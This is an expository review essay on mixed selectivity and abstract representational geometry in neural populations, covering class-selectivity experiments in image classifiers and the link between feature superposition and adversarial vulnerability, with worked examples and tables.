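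The mushroom body, the part of the fly brain that learns about odours, seems to make a similar compromise. The review *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* considers the extreme case in which each odour activates only one of the roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells. The fly would then miss the odour whenever that cell failed to respond. It also could not treat similar odour mixtures alike, because that requires some overlap between the cells they activate.

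### Training in one context and testing in another

Generalising to new combinations of conditions needs a different test. In *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) train a linear decoder to report one variable in some conditions and test it in the conditions they left out. The average accuracy over all such splits is the **cross-condition generalisation performance**. They call the variable abstract if this average is significantly higher than it would be for conditions at random positions in activity space.

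A readout that must report the light is trained only on the two conditions without the tone. If noise is equal in every neuron, the best weights are the difference between the two training patterns, and the best threshold is halfway between the outputs for those patterns. The table shows the results when the tone is on.

| Code | Weights | Threshold | Sum for "tone only" | Sum for "both" | Result |
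|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure: a, b | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Rotated: (a + b)/√2, (b − a)/√2 | (0.71, −0.71) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Correct |
| Lopsided: a + b, a + 2b | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 5 | Always "light on" |
| One neuron per condition | (−1, 1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Guessing |

In the first two codes, the four conditions form a square. Switching on the light moves the activity by the same amount in the same direction whether or not the tone is sounding, so a readout that has learned the direction in one context can use it in the other.

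With one neuron per condition, the four points form a regular tetrahedron. The light moves the activity in one direction without the tone and in a perpendicular direction with it. The readout has learned nothing about the two neurons that respond to the tone, so both new conditions land exactly on its threshold. With the same population, a readout trained on all four conditions can produce all 16 labellings of them.

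Kaufman and colleagues make a common simplification when they write that a linear decoder trained in one context would readily generalise to another if all neurons had linear mixed selectivity. The lopsided code is an exception. It is linear mixed and its four points form a parallelogram, so the direction that the readout learns is still valid. But the parallelogram is so slanted that the tone also shifts the activity along that direction, far enough to push both new conditions over the threshold.

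### Between the square and the tetrahedron

Codes between these extremes can do fairly well at both tasks. Let s be 1 if the light is on and −1 if it is off, and let t be defined the same way for the tone. Suppose three neurons have activities s, t and g·st. The points for the four conditions form a square if g = 0 and a regular tetrahedron if g = 1.

Without the tone, the two training patterns are (−1, −1, g) and (1, −1, −g), so the weights are (2, 0, −2g) and the threshold is 0. When the tone is on, the activity is (s, 1, gs), and the weighted sum is

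2s − 2g²s = 2s(1 − g²)

This has the right sign for any g below 1. For g above 1 the sign is reversed, so the readout gives the wrong answer. The third neuron makes exclusive-or readable for any g above zero. How useful all this is depends on noise. The next table assumes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each neuron.

| g | Light, tested in the context left out of training | Exclusive-or, trained on all conditions |
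|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 91% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 93% |
| 1 | 50% | 98% |

A readout trained on all four conditions decodes the light with 98% accuracy in every row, so ordinary decoding accuracy cannot distinguish these codes.

Bernardi and colleagues call the middle of this range a distorted square, and found in simulations that a wide range of distortions allows both kinds of readout. They also measure the geometry with a **parallelism score**, the cosine of the angle between the directions in which a variable moves the activity in different contexts. For the three neurons above, the score is (1 − g²)/(1 + g²), which falls from 1 for the square to 0 for the tetrahedron. High parallelism usually goes with good generalisation, but the lopsided code has a score of 1 and still fails to generalise.

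### Why rotation changes nothing for a linear readout

The pure and rotated codes gave identical sums in the first of these tests, and this is no accident of the example. Suppose a readout learns its weights w and threshold h by minimising

L(w, h) = Σ_i ℓ(y_i, w · x_i − h) + λ|w|²

where x_i is the activity in training example i, y_i is the correct label, ℓ is any convex loss and λ is positive. The penalty depends only on the length of w, so it has no preferred direction.

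Now rotate the code, replacing every activity x with Qx. If the weights rotate too, the sums do not change, because (Qw) · (Qx) = w · x, and neither does the penalty, because |Qw| = |w|. Every choice of weights for the old code therefore has a partner for the new code with exactly the same loss. If w* is the best choice for the old code, Qw* is the best for the new one. For any further activity pattern z, whether or not its condition appeared in training, the rotated readout computes

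(Qw*) · (Qz) = w* · z

The two readouts give the same answer in every case, even when that answer is wrong. Cross-condition generalisation therefore depends on how the conditions are arranged relative to one another, not on the purity of single neurons.

The result also holds if Q spreads a few pure neurons over a much larger population. The best readout puts no weight on directions that the activity never uses, because that weight would add to the penalty without changing any of the weighted sums. The noise has to rotate along with the code. Rotation doesn't affect noise that is Gaussian, independent and equally strong in every neuron, but it does affect noise that grows with a neuron's activity.

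The proof fails for a penalty that depends on the neuron axes, such as the sum of the absolute weights. For the pure pair trained without the tone, the weights with the smallest penalty are (1, 0), which recover a. For the rotated pair, the weights (0.71, −0.71), (1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41) separate the training patterns equally well and have the same penalty. They compute a, a + b and a − b respectively. Only the first generalises correctly to conditions with the tone, so the pure code has an advantage here. The same could be true for a downstream unit that can use only a few connections.

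### Monkeys switching between two rules

Bernardi and colleagues tested the geometry in two monkeys that had learned two sets of rules for the same four images. For each image, the monkey had to release a button or keep holding it, and a correct response brought a reward for only some images. After 50 to 70 trials, all the rules changed at once without a signal. The monkeys' first response after a change was usually wrong, but they then performed above chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules. They apparently inferred that the whole context had changed.

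The researchers recorded 1,378 neurons: 629 in the hippocampus, 414 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 335 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Each split defines a possible variable, and three of these variables are context, reward value and action.

Just before an image appeared, the populations still carried information about the previous trial. Context and value were abstract in all three areas. Action was abstract only in the two frontal areas, although a decoder could also recover it from the hippocampus. A linear decoder's accuracy, averaged over all 35 splits of the eight conditions, was 0.70 to 0.75. This was significantly higher than for an artificial dataset in which the conditions sat at the corners of a box with the same cross-condition performance. The recorded geometry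 was therefore a distorted box, which allows both kinds of readout. As expected from the rotation argument, neurons selective for a single variable did not contribute disproportionately to the abstract format.

The clearest example of information that does not generalise came from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex after the image appeared. A decoder trained on all conditions recovered the context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but cross-condition performance was at chance.

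Bernardi and colleagues also compared correct trials with errors. Cross-condition performance for context was significantly lower on error trials, by 0.107 in the hippocampus, 0.069 in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and 0.065 in the anterior cingulate. Ordinary decoding accuracy for context fell by 0.069, 0.063 and 0.053, nearly as much in the two frontal areas, but these drops were not significant and their uncertainty was about three times as large. I don't think these data can show whether mistakes come with a change in geometry alone or with a loss of information as well.

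### A decision that transfers to other numbers

In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys compared two numbers, a task that allows a test of transfer to other stimuli. Each display contained 1, 3 or 9 dots. A coloured cue showed the monkeys which response meant "same" only after both displays, so they could not plan a movement while they were deciding.

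The researchers trained decoders on "same" and "different" trials that used only two of the three numbers, then tested them on trials that included the third. They used 537 of the 691 recorded prefrontal neurons and repeated the procedure 20 times with each number left out in turn. Accuracy on the left-out number was well above chance in every case.

For the numbers themselves, however, a decoder trained on the first number could not decode the second, even though many of the neurons that responded to both numbers preferred the same value both times.

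Of the 117 neurons selective for the decision, 68 (58%) were selective for nothing else. For the first and second numbers, the share was 34%. A rotated version of the same activity would have transferred equally well, so these shares are not evidence that pure neurons produce the transfer.

The test is limited because every "different" pair with a number unfamiliar to the decoder also contained a familiar one. Another limit is that the monkeys had practised all the pairs, so the result shows that a simple readout could generalise in this way, but not that the monkeys did.

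### Networks that learn several tasks

In *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, Johnston and Fusi (2023) tested whether learning many tasks is enough to produce an abstract geometry. They passed five continuous variables through a network that scrambled them into a sparse code of about 190 dimensions, in which about 4% of the units were active for any stimulus. A classifier trained on one half of the space of variables performed well there and much worse in the other half.

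A second network received this scrambled code and learned one or more yes/no tasks. Each task divided the five-dimensional space with a random flat boundary, so its answer depended on one weighted sum of the variables. With one task, activity in the layer before the output collapsed onto a line. With two, a flat two-dimensional structure began to appear. With at least as many tasks as variables, the network recovered an abstract representation of all five, and classifiers trained on half of the space worked in the other half. Reinforcement learning gave similar results.

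The number of tasks matters because a network trained on one task needs to keep only one weighted sum of the variables, whereas five different sums together determine all five variables. These tasks reward a particular geometry but no particular rotation of it, so they create an incentive to generalise but not to form pure neurons.

Bernardi and colleagues had seen the same effect on a smaller scale. They trained a network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. The digits' appearance is little help with either question. Like the recorded populations, the network's simulated populations represented several variables in an abstract format while leaving many others decodable.

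### Newer tests in people and language models

A recent study of the human hippocampus shows that generalisation can be selective. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded neurons while participants used a joystick to chase moving prey on a screen. Single neurons mixed the positions of the participant, the prey and a predator with gaze direction. Position decoders transferred across agents and gaze, but did not transfer significantly to the prey that the participant was not chasing (accuracy 0.44, p = 0.98). The geometry may therefore depend on what matters for the current action, or the neurons may have carried little information about the other prey.

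Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, went further and changed the geometry. They turned the monkeys' task into text, with four made-up words, two possible answers and rules that reversed without warning. A session counted as showing inference if the answer after the first error was correct more often than chance. They took this criterion from *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024), a study of single-neuron recordings in people.

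In sessions that showed inference, humans recovered to more than 90% accuracy after one error, and open-weight models recovered to about 80%. These sessions were much more common in humans. In them, the models' internal activity represented context in an abstract geometry, mostly in the middle and upper layers.

Two interventions provide evidence beyond correlation. Fine-tuning the models on sequences from the task raised the parallelism score by about 33% and cross-condition performance by about 13%. When Zeng and Wang instead added a training term that pushed the upper layers towards the abstract geometry, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common. This is stronger evidence than the monkeys' error trials because the researchers manipulated the geometry directly. Extra training also changes other things in a model, so a control training term that alters the geometry in an unhelpful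 way would strengthen the case.

### Do mixed codes generalise better?

Linear mixed codes and pure codes both generalise to new combinations of conditions far better than a code with one neuron per condition. A linear mixed code does as well as a pure code if it is a rotation of it, and worse if it is lopsided.

*Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* proposes that linear mixed neurons help a population to generalise across what an animal is looking at and its social state. The linearity plausibly helps, but to show that mixing also contributes, a study would have to compare linear mixed neurons with pure neurons that carry equally strong signals. The rotation argument predicts that an ordinary linear readout would generalise equally well from both.

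Nonlinear mixing can improve generalisation to noisy repeats of known conditions because it puts those conditions further apart, but it usually makes transfer to new combinations harder. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* uses two extremes as models of what learning might do to a population. A population with random nonlinear mixing discriminates well but generalises poorly, while one whose neurons have only the selectivity that a task demands generalises well but discriminates poorly.

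The ReLU networks that Fanthomme and Monasson trained to keep running totals fall in between. If there are two totals, each either 1 or −1, and the tuning directions are evenly spread, the four states form a distorted square with g² = 1 − 2/π, so g is about 0.6. With pure ReLU neurons that have the same total squared activity, the states form an exact square. At the noise level in the table above, a readout trained on one total while the other is negative, and tested while it is positive, is 98% accurate with the pure neurons and 86% accurate with the mixed ones. A readout for exclusive-or is 50% accurate with the pure neurons and 89% accurate with the mixed ones.

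## Experiments that raise or lower selectivity in image classifiers

Researchers can also test what mixing does for a network by changing how selective its neurons are during training and then measuring its performance. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos did this in two 2020 studies, which people often cite as evidence that mixed codes improve generalisation and robustness. Both studies used small convolutional image classifiers and measured a narrower kind of selectivity than the neuroscience experiments do.

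### The class selectivity index

A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so its basic unit is a feature map, a grid of neurons that respond to the same pattern in different places. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, average a unit's activity over the grid to get one number per image, and then over all the images of each class. The class selectivity index is

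SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that drives it most and μ_rest is its average activity for all the other classes. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one.

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), an earlier paper that Morcos co-wrote, adapted the index from measures used in neuroscience. A unit with a little information about every class would score low on it, so the paper repeated its analyses with a measure of information that does not have this problem, and the results were similar.

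In an 18-layer network, ResNet18, trained on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the average selectivity index was 0.35. A unit with that index responds about 2.1 times as strongly to its preferred class as it does to the other classes on average. A unit that responded equally to 100 of the 200 classes and not at all to the rest would score 0.34. Units in ordinary classifiers are therefore far from responding to only one class each.

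### Why not simply delete units?

Earlier researchers had mostly tested whether selective units matter by deleting them from trained networks, and their results conflicted. The 2018 paper found that networks with more selective units generalised no better, and sometimes worse. A second group found the same when deleting single units, but selectivity seemed mildly helpful when it deleted many units together. A third found that deleting a selective unit lowered accuracy on particular classes, not always the one the unit preferred, but that gains on other classes often hid the loss in overall accuracy.

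Leavitt and Morcos give two reasons to distrust experiments that delete units. Several units may carry the same information, so deleting one has little effect even if the information is essential. Deletion also removes a unit from a network that has already learned to rely on it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units.

They instead added the index to the training loss:

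loss = cross-entropy − α × (mean index)

The training loss combines cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, with a selectivity term weighted by α. When α is negative, selective units increase the loss, so training discourages them; a positive α encourages them. The term averages selectivity over the units in each layer and then over the layers, because deeper layers have more units and would otherwise dominate the mean. It leaves out the output layer, whose units have to be selective for classes. The method works only because the selectivity index is differentiable, so gradient descent can act on it directly.

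### Accuracy

Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α, starting from different random weights. The table shows the results of lowering selectivity in three networks. CIFAR10, the second dataset, has ten classes.

| Network and images | Mean index without the penalty | Mean index with the penalty | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | 51.6% to 53.6% |
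| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | Down about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | Down 0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | Down about 1 point |

Only ResNet18 improved, and its performance began to fall once its mean selectivity index dropped below about 0.10. The other two networks got only slightly worse, even with almost no class selectivity left in their units. The evidence that networks can work without class-selective units is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they work better without them.

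Raising selectivity lowered accuracy in all three networks. In ResNet18, accuracy fell significantly at α = 0.1, the smallest positive value tested, and was about 25% at α = 5. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out two simple explanations. Permanently silent units explained little of the drop, because the penalty had silenced many units in ResNet20 and an activation function that made them all active again hardly improved accuracy. Nor were units reaching a high index by responding to only a few images, since most still responded to more than 80% of images when accuracy had already dropped by about five points.

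The penalty's effect also depends on which layers it is applied to. In ResNet18, lowering selectivity in only the first three layers improved accuracy, but lowering it in only the last three added less than half a point at best. In ResNet20, lowering selectivity in the last three layers reduced accuracy. Early layers typically respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so class-selective units there may make the network rely on incidental features of the training images.

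The two-point improvement could also come from a general reduction in overfitting. Tiny ImageNet has only 500 training images per class, and many penalties that reduce overfitting improve accuracy on such a dataset. Comparing this penalty with an equally strong one unrelated to classes would show how much of the gain comes from the change in selectivity.

### Checking that selectivity had not just moved

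The penalty measures selectivity one unit at a time, so a network could reduce it by rotating its code, which would spread each class over many units without any loss to a linear readout. The network could also raise every unit's baseline, which the next layer can cancel with its threshold. For example, a unit with activities of 1 for cats and 0 for everything else has an index of 1. If its baseline rises by 1, the activities become 2 and 1, and the index falls to 0.33.

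The first check used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two populations' activities that match best. The distance it gives between two layers is zero if one layer's activity is a rotation or any other invertible linear transformation of the other's, with or without shifted baselines. Networks trained from different starting weights always differ somewhat, so Leavitt and Morcos compared the distances between networks with and without the penalty to the distances between networks trained with the same penalty. If the penalty had only rotated the code, the two sets of distances would have been similar. Instead, the distances between networks with and without the penalty were significantly larger for every negative α in ResNet20 and for all but the weakest in ResNet18, and the difference grew with the strength of the penalty.

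This shows that the penalty changed the code in a way that no linear transformation can undo, but it doesn't show that selectivity fell. The second check tested for that directly. For each layer, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the rotation of activity space that gave the highest mean index, after shifting each new axis so that its lowest activity was zero. They chose the rotation on one set of images and measured the index on another. The highest index they could find fell as the penalty grew, so selectivity had declined along other directions as well as along the neuron axes.

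In the last two convolutional layers, however, the highest recoverable index was nearly the same at every penalty strength. This is expected near the output. The output layer computes each class score as a weighted sum, so an accurate network must have directions there that separate the classes, whether or not single units do. The penalty could have mostly moved selectivity off the neuron axes in those layers, but it removed some selectivity in earlier layers.

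### Corrupted images and adversarial images

The second study, Leavitt and Morcos (2020), *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, tested the same kind of network on images altered in two ways. Corruptions such as noise, blur or a change of brightness do not depend on the network, and they test average-case robustness. Adversarial perturbations are tiny changes that an attacker computes from the network's weights to make it fail, and they test worst-case robustness.

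To test average-case robustness, Leavitt and Morcos corrupted images in 15 ways, at five levels of severity. With α = −2, ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted images rose from 13.5% to 17%, a relative gain of 26%. Its accuracy on clean images never rose by more than 4% in relative terms, so the improvement isn't just a side effect of a better classifier. Accuracy improved for all 15 corruptions in ResNet18, for 14 of the 15 in the larger ResNet50, and for 14 of 19 in ResNet20 on CIFAR10. Accuracy of 17% is still poor, although random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%.

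They used two standard attacks to test the worst case. The fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss changes with each pixel and moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this in smaller steps and keeps each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value.

Networks with low class selectivity were more robust to corruption but less robust to adversarial attack. Differences in clean accuracy hid the adversarial effect when attacks were weak, but under stronger attacks the most selective networks generally kept the most accuracy. The study therefore supports the claim that mixed or distributed codes are robust to corruption, but not the claim that they are robust in general.

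Some networks resist attacks only because their gradients give the attacker no useful information. To test for this, Leavitt and Morcos created adversarial images by attacking networks trained without the penalty, then tested the other networks on those images. The selective networks still did better when the perturbations were strong, so uninformative gradients don't fully explain their advantage.

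They also tried ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that image classifiers reliably get wrong. Raising or lowering class selectivity made no difference there.

Robustness and selectivity seem to affect each other. Training networks with AugMix, which mixes several distorted versions of each image, lowered class selectivity slightly. Training them on adversarial images made with projected gradient descent (PGD) raised it, and stronger attacks raised it more. These training methods also change much else, including the number of permanently silent units, so the results are weaker evidence than those from the penalty.

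### Why the two kinds of robustness come apart

Random changes to an image's pixels partly cancel in a network's output, but an attacker can choose changes that add up. Suppose an output depends equally on each of the 12,288 numbers in a Tiny ImageNet image (64 × 64 pixels in three colours), and each number changes by the same small amount. If the signs are random, the typical change in the output is proportional to √12,288, or about 111. An attacker who chooses the signs can make the change about 111 times larger. Spreading information over many inputs or units can therefore protect a network from noise and still leave it open to an attacker who can change all of them at once.

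Leavitt and Morcos offer a similar explanation for their networks and support it with three measurements. The first is sensitivity, or how much a network's outputs change when its input changes slightly. Sensitivity was higher in low-selectivity networks, so an attacker needs a smaller perturbation to change their answers.

The second concerns how strongly each unit's activity responds to small changes in each image, measured by the size of the unit's gradient. In high-selectivity networks, this varied a lot across images and units. It varied less in low-selectivity networks, so the attacker could use more of the units on any given image.

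The third is dimensionality, which Leavitt and Morcos measured as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activity. Low-selectivity networks had higher-dimensional activity in their early layers, and both corruptions and adversarial perturbations changed that activity along more dimensions than in high-selectivity networks. Adversarial perturbations changed it along many more dimensions than corruptions did. Leavitt and Morcos call this a larger "attack surface". The extra dimensions that let a readout compute more functions may therefore also give an attacker more ways to change the network's activity.

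All three measurements change with the penalty, so the study doesn't establish which of them causes the vulnerability. The measurements also explain the worst case better than the average case. Units in low-selectivity networks are more sensitive to small changes on average, which should make corrupted images harder for those networks to classify, not easier. The units' greater consistency may compensate, but Leavitt and Morcos report only that the two occur together.

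### Low class selectivity is not mixed selectivity

Whether these results are relevant to mixed selectivity depends on what the index measures, which is how a unit's activity varies with one variable, the class of the image. Mixed selectivity is about how many variables the activity depends on. Suppose a network sees equal numbers of cats and dogs, by day and by night, and each unit in the table has an activity of 1 in the conditions listed and 0 otherwise.

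| The unit is active for | Class selectivity index | Selectivity for animal and light |
|---|---|---|
| Cats, by day or night | 1 | Pure |
| Cats by day only | 1 | Nonlinear mixed |
| Daylight, with either animal | 0 | Pure |
| Cats by day and dogs by night | 0 | Nonlinear mixed |

A unit at either extreme of the index can be pure or mixed, so a penalty on the index could replace a pure unit for the animal with a pure unit for the light, without any mixing. In real networks, the units that replace class-selective ones probably respond to shapes, colours and textures that many classes share. The index cannot show whether these units are pure or mixed with respect to such features.

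The index is a poor guide to mixed selectivity even if we treat each class as a separate variable, as interpretability researchers do when they call a unit that responds to cats and aeroplanes polysemantic. A unit that responds equally to two unrelated classes out of 200 and to no others has an index of 0.99, so it would count as highly selective. Each image also has only one label, so the classes are mutually exclusive and are not the independent variables that a test of mixed selectivity requires.

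The index can mislead even about a single class. Ella Gale and colleagues argued in 2019 that such measures give misleading estimates of how selective units are, and *Representations learnt by SGD and Adaptive learning rules* (2022) lists this objection among the limitations of its own analysis. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a unit that responds to ten cat pictures and nothing else, which has an index of 1 although it misses almost every cat. They compared the index with precision, the share of a unit's most activating images that belong to the most common class among them. For CIFAR10, they used the top 1,000 images, the number in each class of the test set. Only ten images activate this unit, so the other 990 have zero activity. About a tenth of those are cats, so the unit's precision is 0.11.

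Lowering the index also consistently lowered precision, so the main finding does not depend on which of the two measures is used. In ResNet20 at high positive α, however, the two measures diverged, which makes the results for the most selective networks harder to interpret.

The two studies support the limited conclusion that convolutional classifiers don't need units that specialise in one class, and can be more accurate or cope better with corrupted images when training discourages such units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests, based on the same results, that class selectivity in single neurons "may be a red herring" for understanding how networks work. Testing mixed selectivity would require images that vary independently in at least two labelled ways, such as object and background, and a penalty on the interaction between them.

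### Overlapping features and adversarial attacks

Later work on adversarial attacks has focused on directions in activity space instead of single units. Researchers have investigated whether superposition makes networks vulnerable. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. An attacker could then change one feature by nudging many others that slightly overlap with it.

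The effect is easy to calculate for a linear readout. Suppose a layer stores features as directions of length 1 and reads each one back along the same direction. If an attacker changes each feature i by δ_i, the readout of feature 1 changes by the sum, over all features, of δ_i times the overlap (the dot product) between directions i and 1. If the squared changes must add up to η², the best attack makes each δ_i proportional to the overlap, which moves the readout by η times the square root of the sum of the squared overlaps. With perpendicular directions that sum is 1, so the readout moves by η. With 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the sum is 100/20 = 5, so the readout moves by 2.24η.

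*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) first reported the link between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in small trained networks, where vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension. The paper drew only cautious conclusions about real networks, because there are good explanations of adversarial examples that don't involve superposition. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether each affects the other. Their networks compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. Making the features rarer in the training data increased both superposition and vulnerability. Training on equal parts clean and adversarial examples reduced both.

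Vulnerability dipped during this rise when the network arranged its features in opposite pairs, like the features in Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder that share a neuron with weights of 1 and −1. Gorton and Lewis suspect that some arrangements of overlapping features are less vulnerable than others with the same number of features per dimension, but they did not establish why.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out which attack is best. They studied a network that adds up the evidence for each of several classes, passes it through a narrow linear layer and picks the class with the most evidence. If E is the matrix that maps inputs to the narrow layer, and w_s and w_t are the decoders for the true class and the class that the attacker wants, the most effective small change to the input points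 along

Eᵀ(w_t − w_s)

A standard algorithm that did not use the formula found attacks pointing in nearly the same direction, with cosines of 0.92 to 0.97, compared with 0 for random directions. The table gives the accuracy under attack for two widths of the narrow layer.

| Width of the narrow layer | One class per dimension | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
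| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The number of classes also rises along each row, which makes the task harder. The added difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the network kept 87% accuracy with ten classes in five dimensions but only 11% with eight classes in two. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the network's answer without also changing the correct one.

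This gives a clearer answer for mixed selectivity than the class selectivity studies do. Rotating the narrow layer replaces E with QE and each decoder w with Qw, so the best attack is (QE)ᵀQ(w_t − w_s) = Eᵀ(w_t − w_s), the same as before. The attack therefore doesn't depend on how pure or mixed the layer's neurons are. A mixed layer is no more vulnerable than a pure one if its features remain perpendicular. Networks with more neurons than they need, such as those that Fanthomme and Monasson trained to keep a few running totals, can be completely mixed without their features having to overlap.

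The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted narrow layers into vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, and compared how attacks affected classes other than the true class and the target. On CIFAR10, the overlaps between decoders predicted these effects well when the layer had two dimensions (correlation 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Strong weight decay had a similar effect without a narrow layer, because it reduced the number of dimensions the activity used. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that these transformers' accuracy under attack was low at every width and hardly changed. The overlaps predict what successful attacks look like, but these results are not evidence that narrower layers made the transformers easier to attack. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition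 is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition in a real network, so they compared ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet to withstand adversarial attacks of different strengths. They trained sparse autoencoders on each network's activity and found lower reconstruction error in the more robust networks, which they interpreted as less superposition. In the last layer, images altered by a PGD attack activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did. Reconstruction error is an indirect measure of superposition, since activity can become easier to reconstruct even if its features overlap just as much.

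The result is compatible with the 2020 finding that adversarial training makes units more class-selective, since a network with less overlap can more easily give each feature its own unit. But *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), which estimates the number of features from how activity spreads over a sparse autoencoder's features, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. The estimated number of features grew when the task was simple for the size of the network, and shrank only when the task was demanding or the network small. If that holds up, a robust network with spare capacity may represent more features than an ordinary one, and neither class selectivity nor a count of features will reliably predict how it responds to an attack.

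## What mixed neurons mean for interpreting a network

Researchers studying how a trained network works often begin by labelling its neurons. They collect the inputs that activate a neuron most, look for what those inputs have in common and write a short description, such as "French text". If the neuron also responds to chess notation, the label is incomplete, and switching the neuron off to remove the network's ability to process French will also damage its ability to process chess notation.

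How a researcher can deal with mixed neurons depends on why they are mixed. If the network has only rotated its features off the neuron axes, a researcher can rotate them back and label the new axes. Rotation can't work if the network represents more features than it has neurons, because there are too few axes to give each feature its own. Such a shortage of neurons gives a network an incentive to mix features, but Fanthomme and Monasson's networks had more neurons than they needed.

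### Too few neurons for the features

The standard demonstration is in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A small network squeezes d features into m dimensions, with m smaller than d, and then tries to recover them:

h = f₁w₁ + … + f_d w_d

output i = ReLU(w_i · h + b_i)

Here f_i is the value of feature i, w_i its direction and b_i a bias. The model resembles Lecomte and colleagues' autoencoder, but it has fewer dimensions than features and no L1 penalty, and several features can be active at once. The loss is the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

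The number of features the network represents depends on sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is zero. With five features in two dimensions and no sparsity, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

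A simplified pentagon shows why sparsity matters. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and each bias is −0.447. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so an active feature adds 1.447 × cos 72° = 0.447 to each neighbour's output, and the bias cancels it.

| Active features | Their outputs | Other outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0 |
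| Two neighbours | 1.45 each | 0 |
| Two that are not neighbours | 0 each | 0.45 for the feature between them |

In the last row, the network's output omits both active features and includes one that is absent. If each feature is active on half of the inputs, independently of the others, 81% of inputs have at least two active features. If each is active on 10% of inputs (90% sparsity), 8% do.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out exactly when sharing is worthwhile in a related model. Their network has to output a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², where v_i is the importance of feature i, and it has too few neurons to do so perfectly. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

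(k − 1) Σ_i (|w_i|² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (w_i · w_j)²

The first sum penalises giving a feature the wrong strength, and the second penalises overlap between features. The kurtosis k, the average of x⁴, measures how much of a feature's variance comes from rare, large values. When k is large, the first sum dominates and overlap adds relatively little to the loss.

At the optimum, the most important features each get a dimension of their own, the least important get none, and those in between share dimensions. Sharing occurs only if the features' kurtosis, k, is above 3, the value for a Gaussian variable. A feature that is zero except for occasional values of equal size and either sign has a kurtosis of 1/p, where p is how often it is non-zero, so sharing requires p to be below a third. At p = 1%, the most important feature that shares dimensions can be about 50 times as important as the least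 important one that does.

### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, and the network stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU decoder estimates feature 1 as max(h, 0) and feature 2 as max(−h, 0). These estimates are correct unless both features are active, in which case h is 0 and both estimates are 0.

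Each feature therefore has a squared error of 1 on a fraction p² of inputs. Its variance is p(1 − p), so the decoder explains a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of the variance, which approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder explains exactly half of either feature's variance, whatever the value of p, because the other feature contributes half of the variance of h.

| Each feature is active on | Variance explained by the ReLU decoder | Variance explained by the best linear decoder | Total error, both features stored | Total error, one feature stored |
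|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of inputs | 0% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 75% | 50% | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 89% | 50% | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 99% | 50% | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The two error columns show an error of 2p² for storing both features (with the ReLU decoder) and p for storing one, so storing both is better whenever p is below a half. The comparison is slightly biased toward sharing because it assumes that a network storing only one feature outputs 0 for the other. If it output the average, p, its error would be p(1 − p), and sharing would be better only for p below a third.

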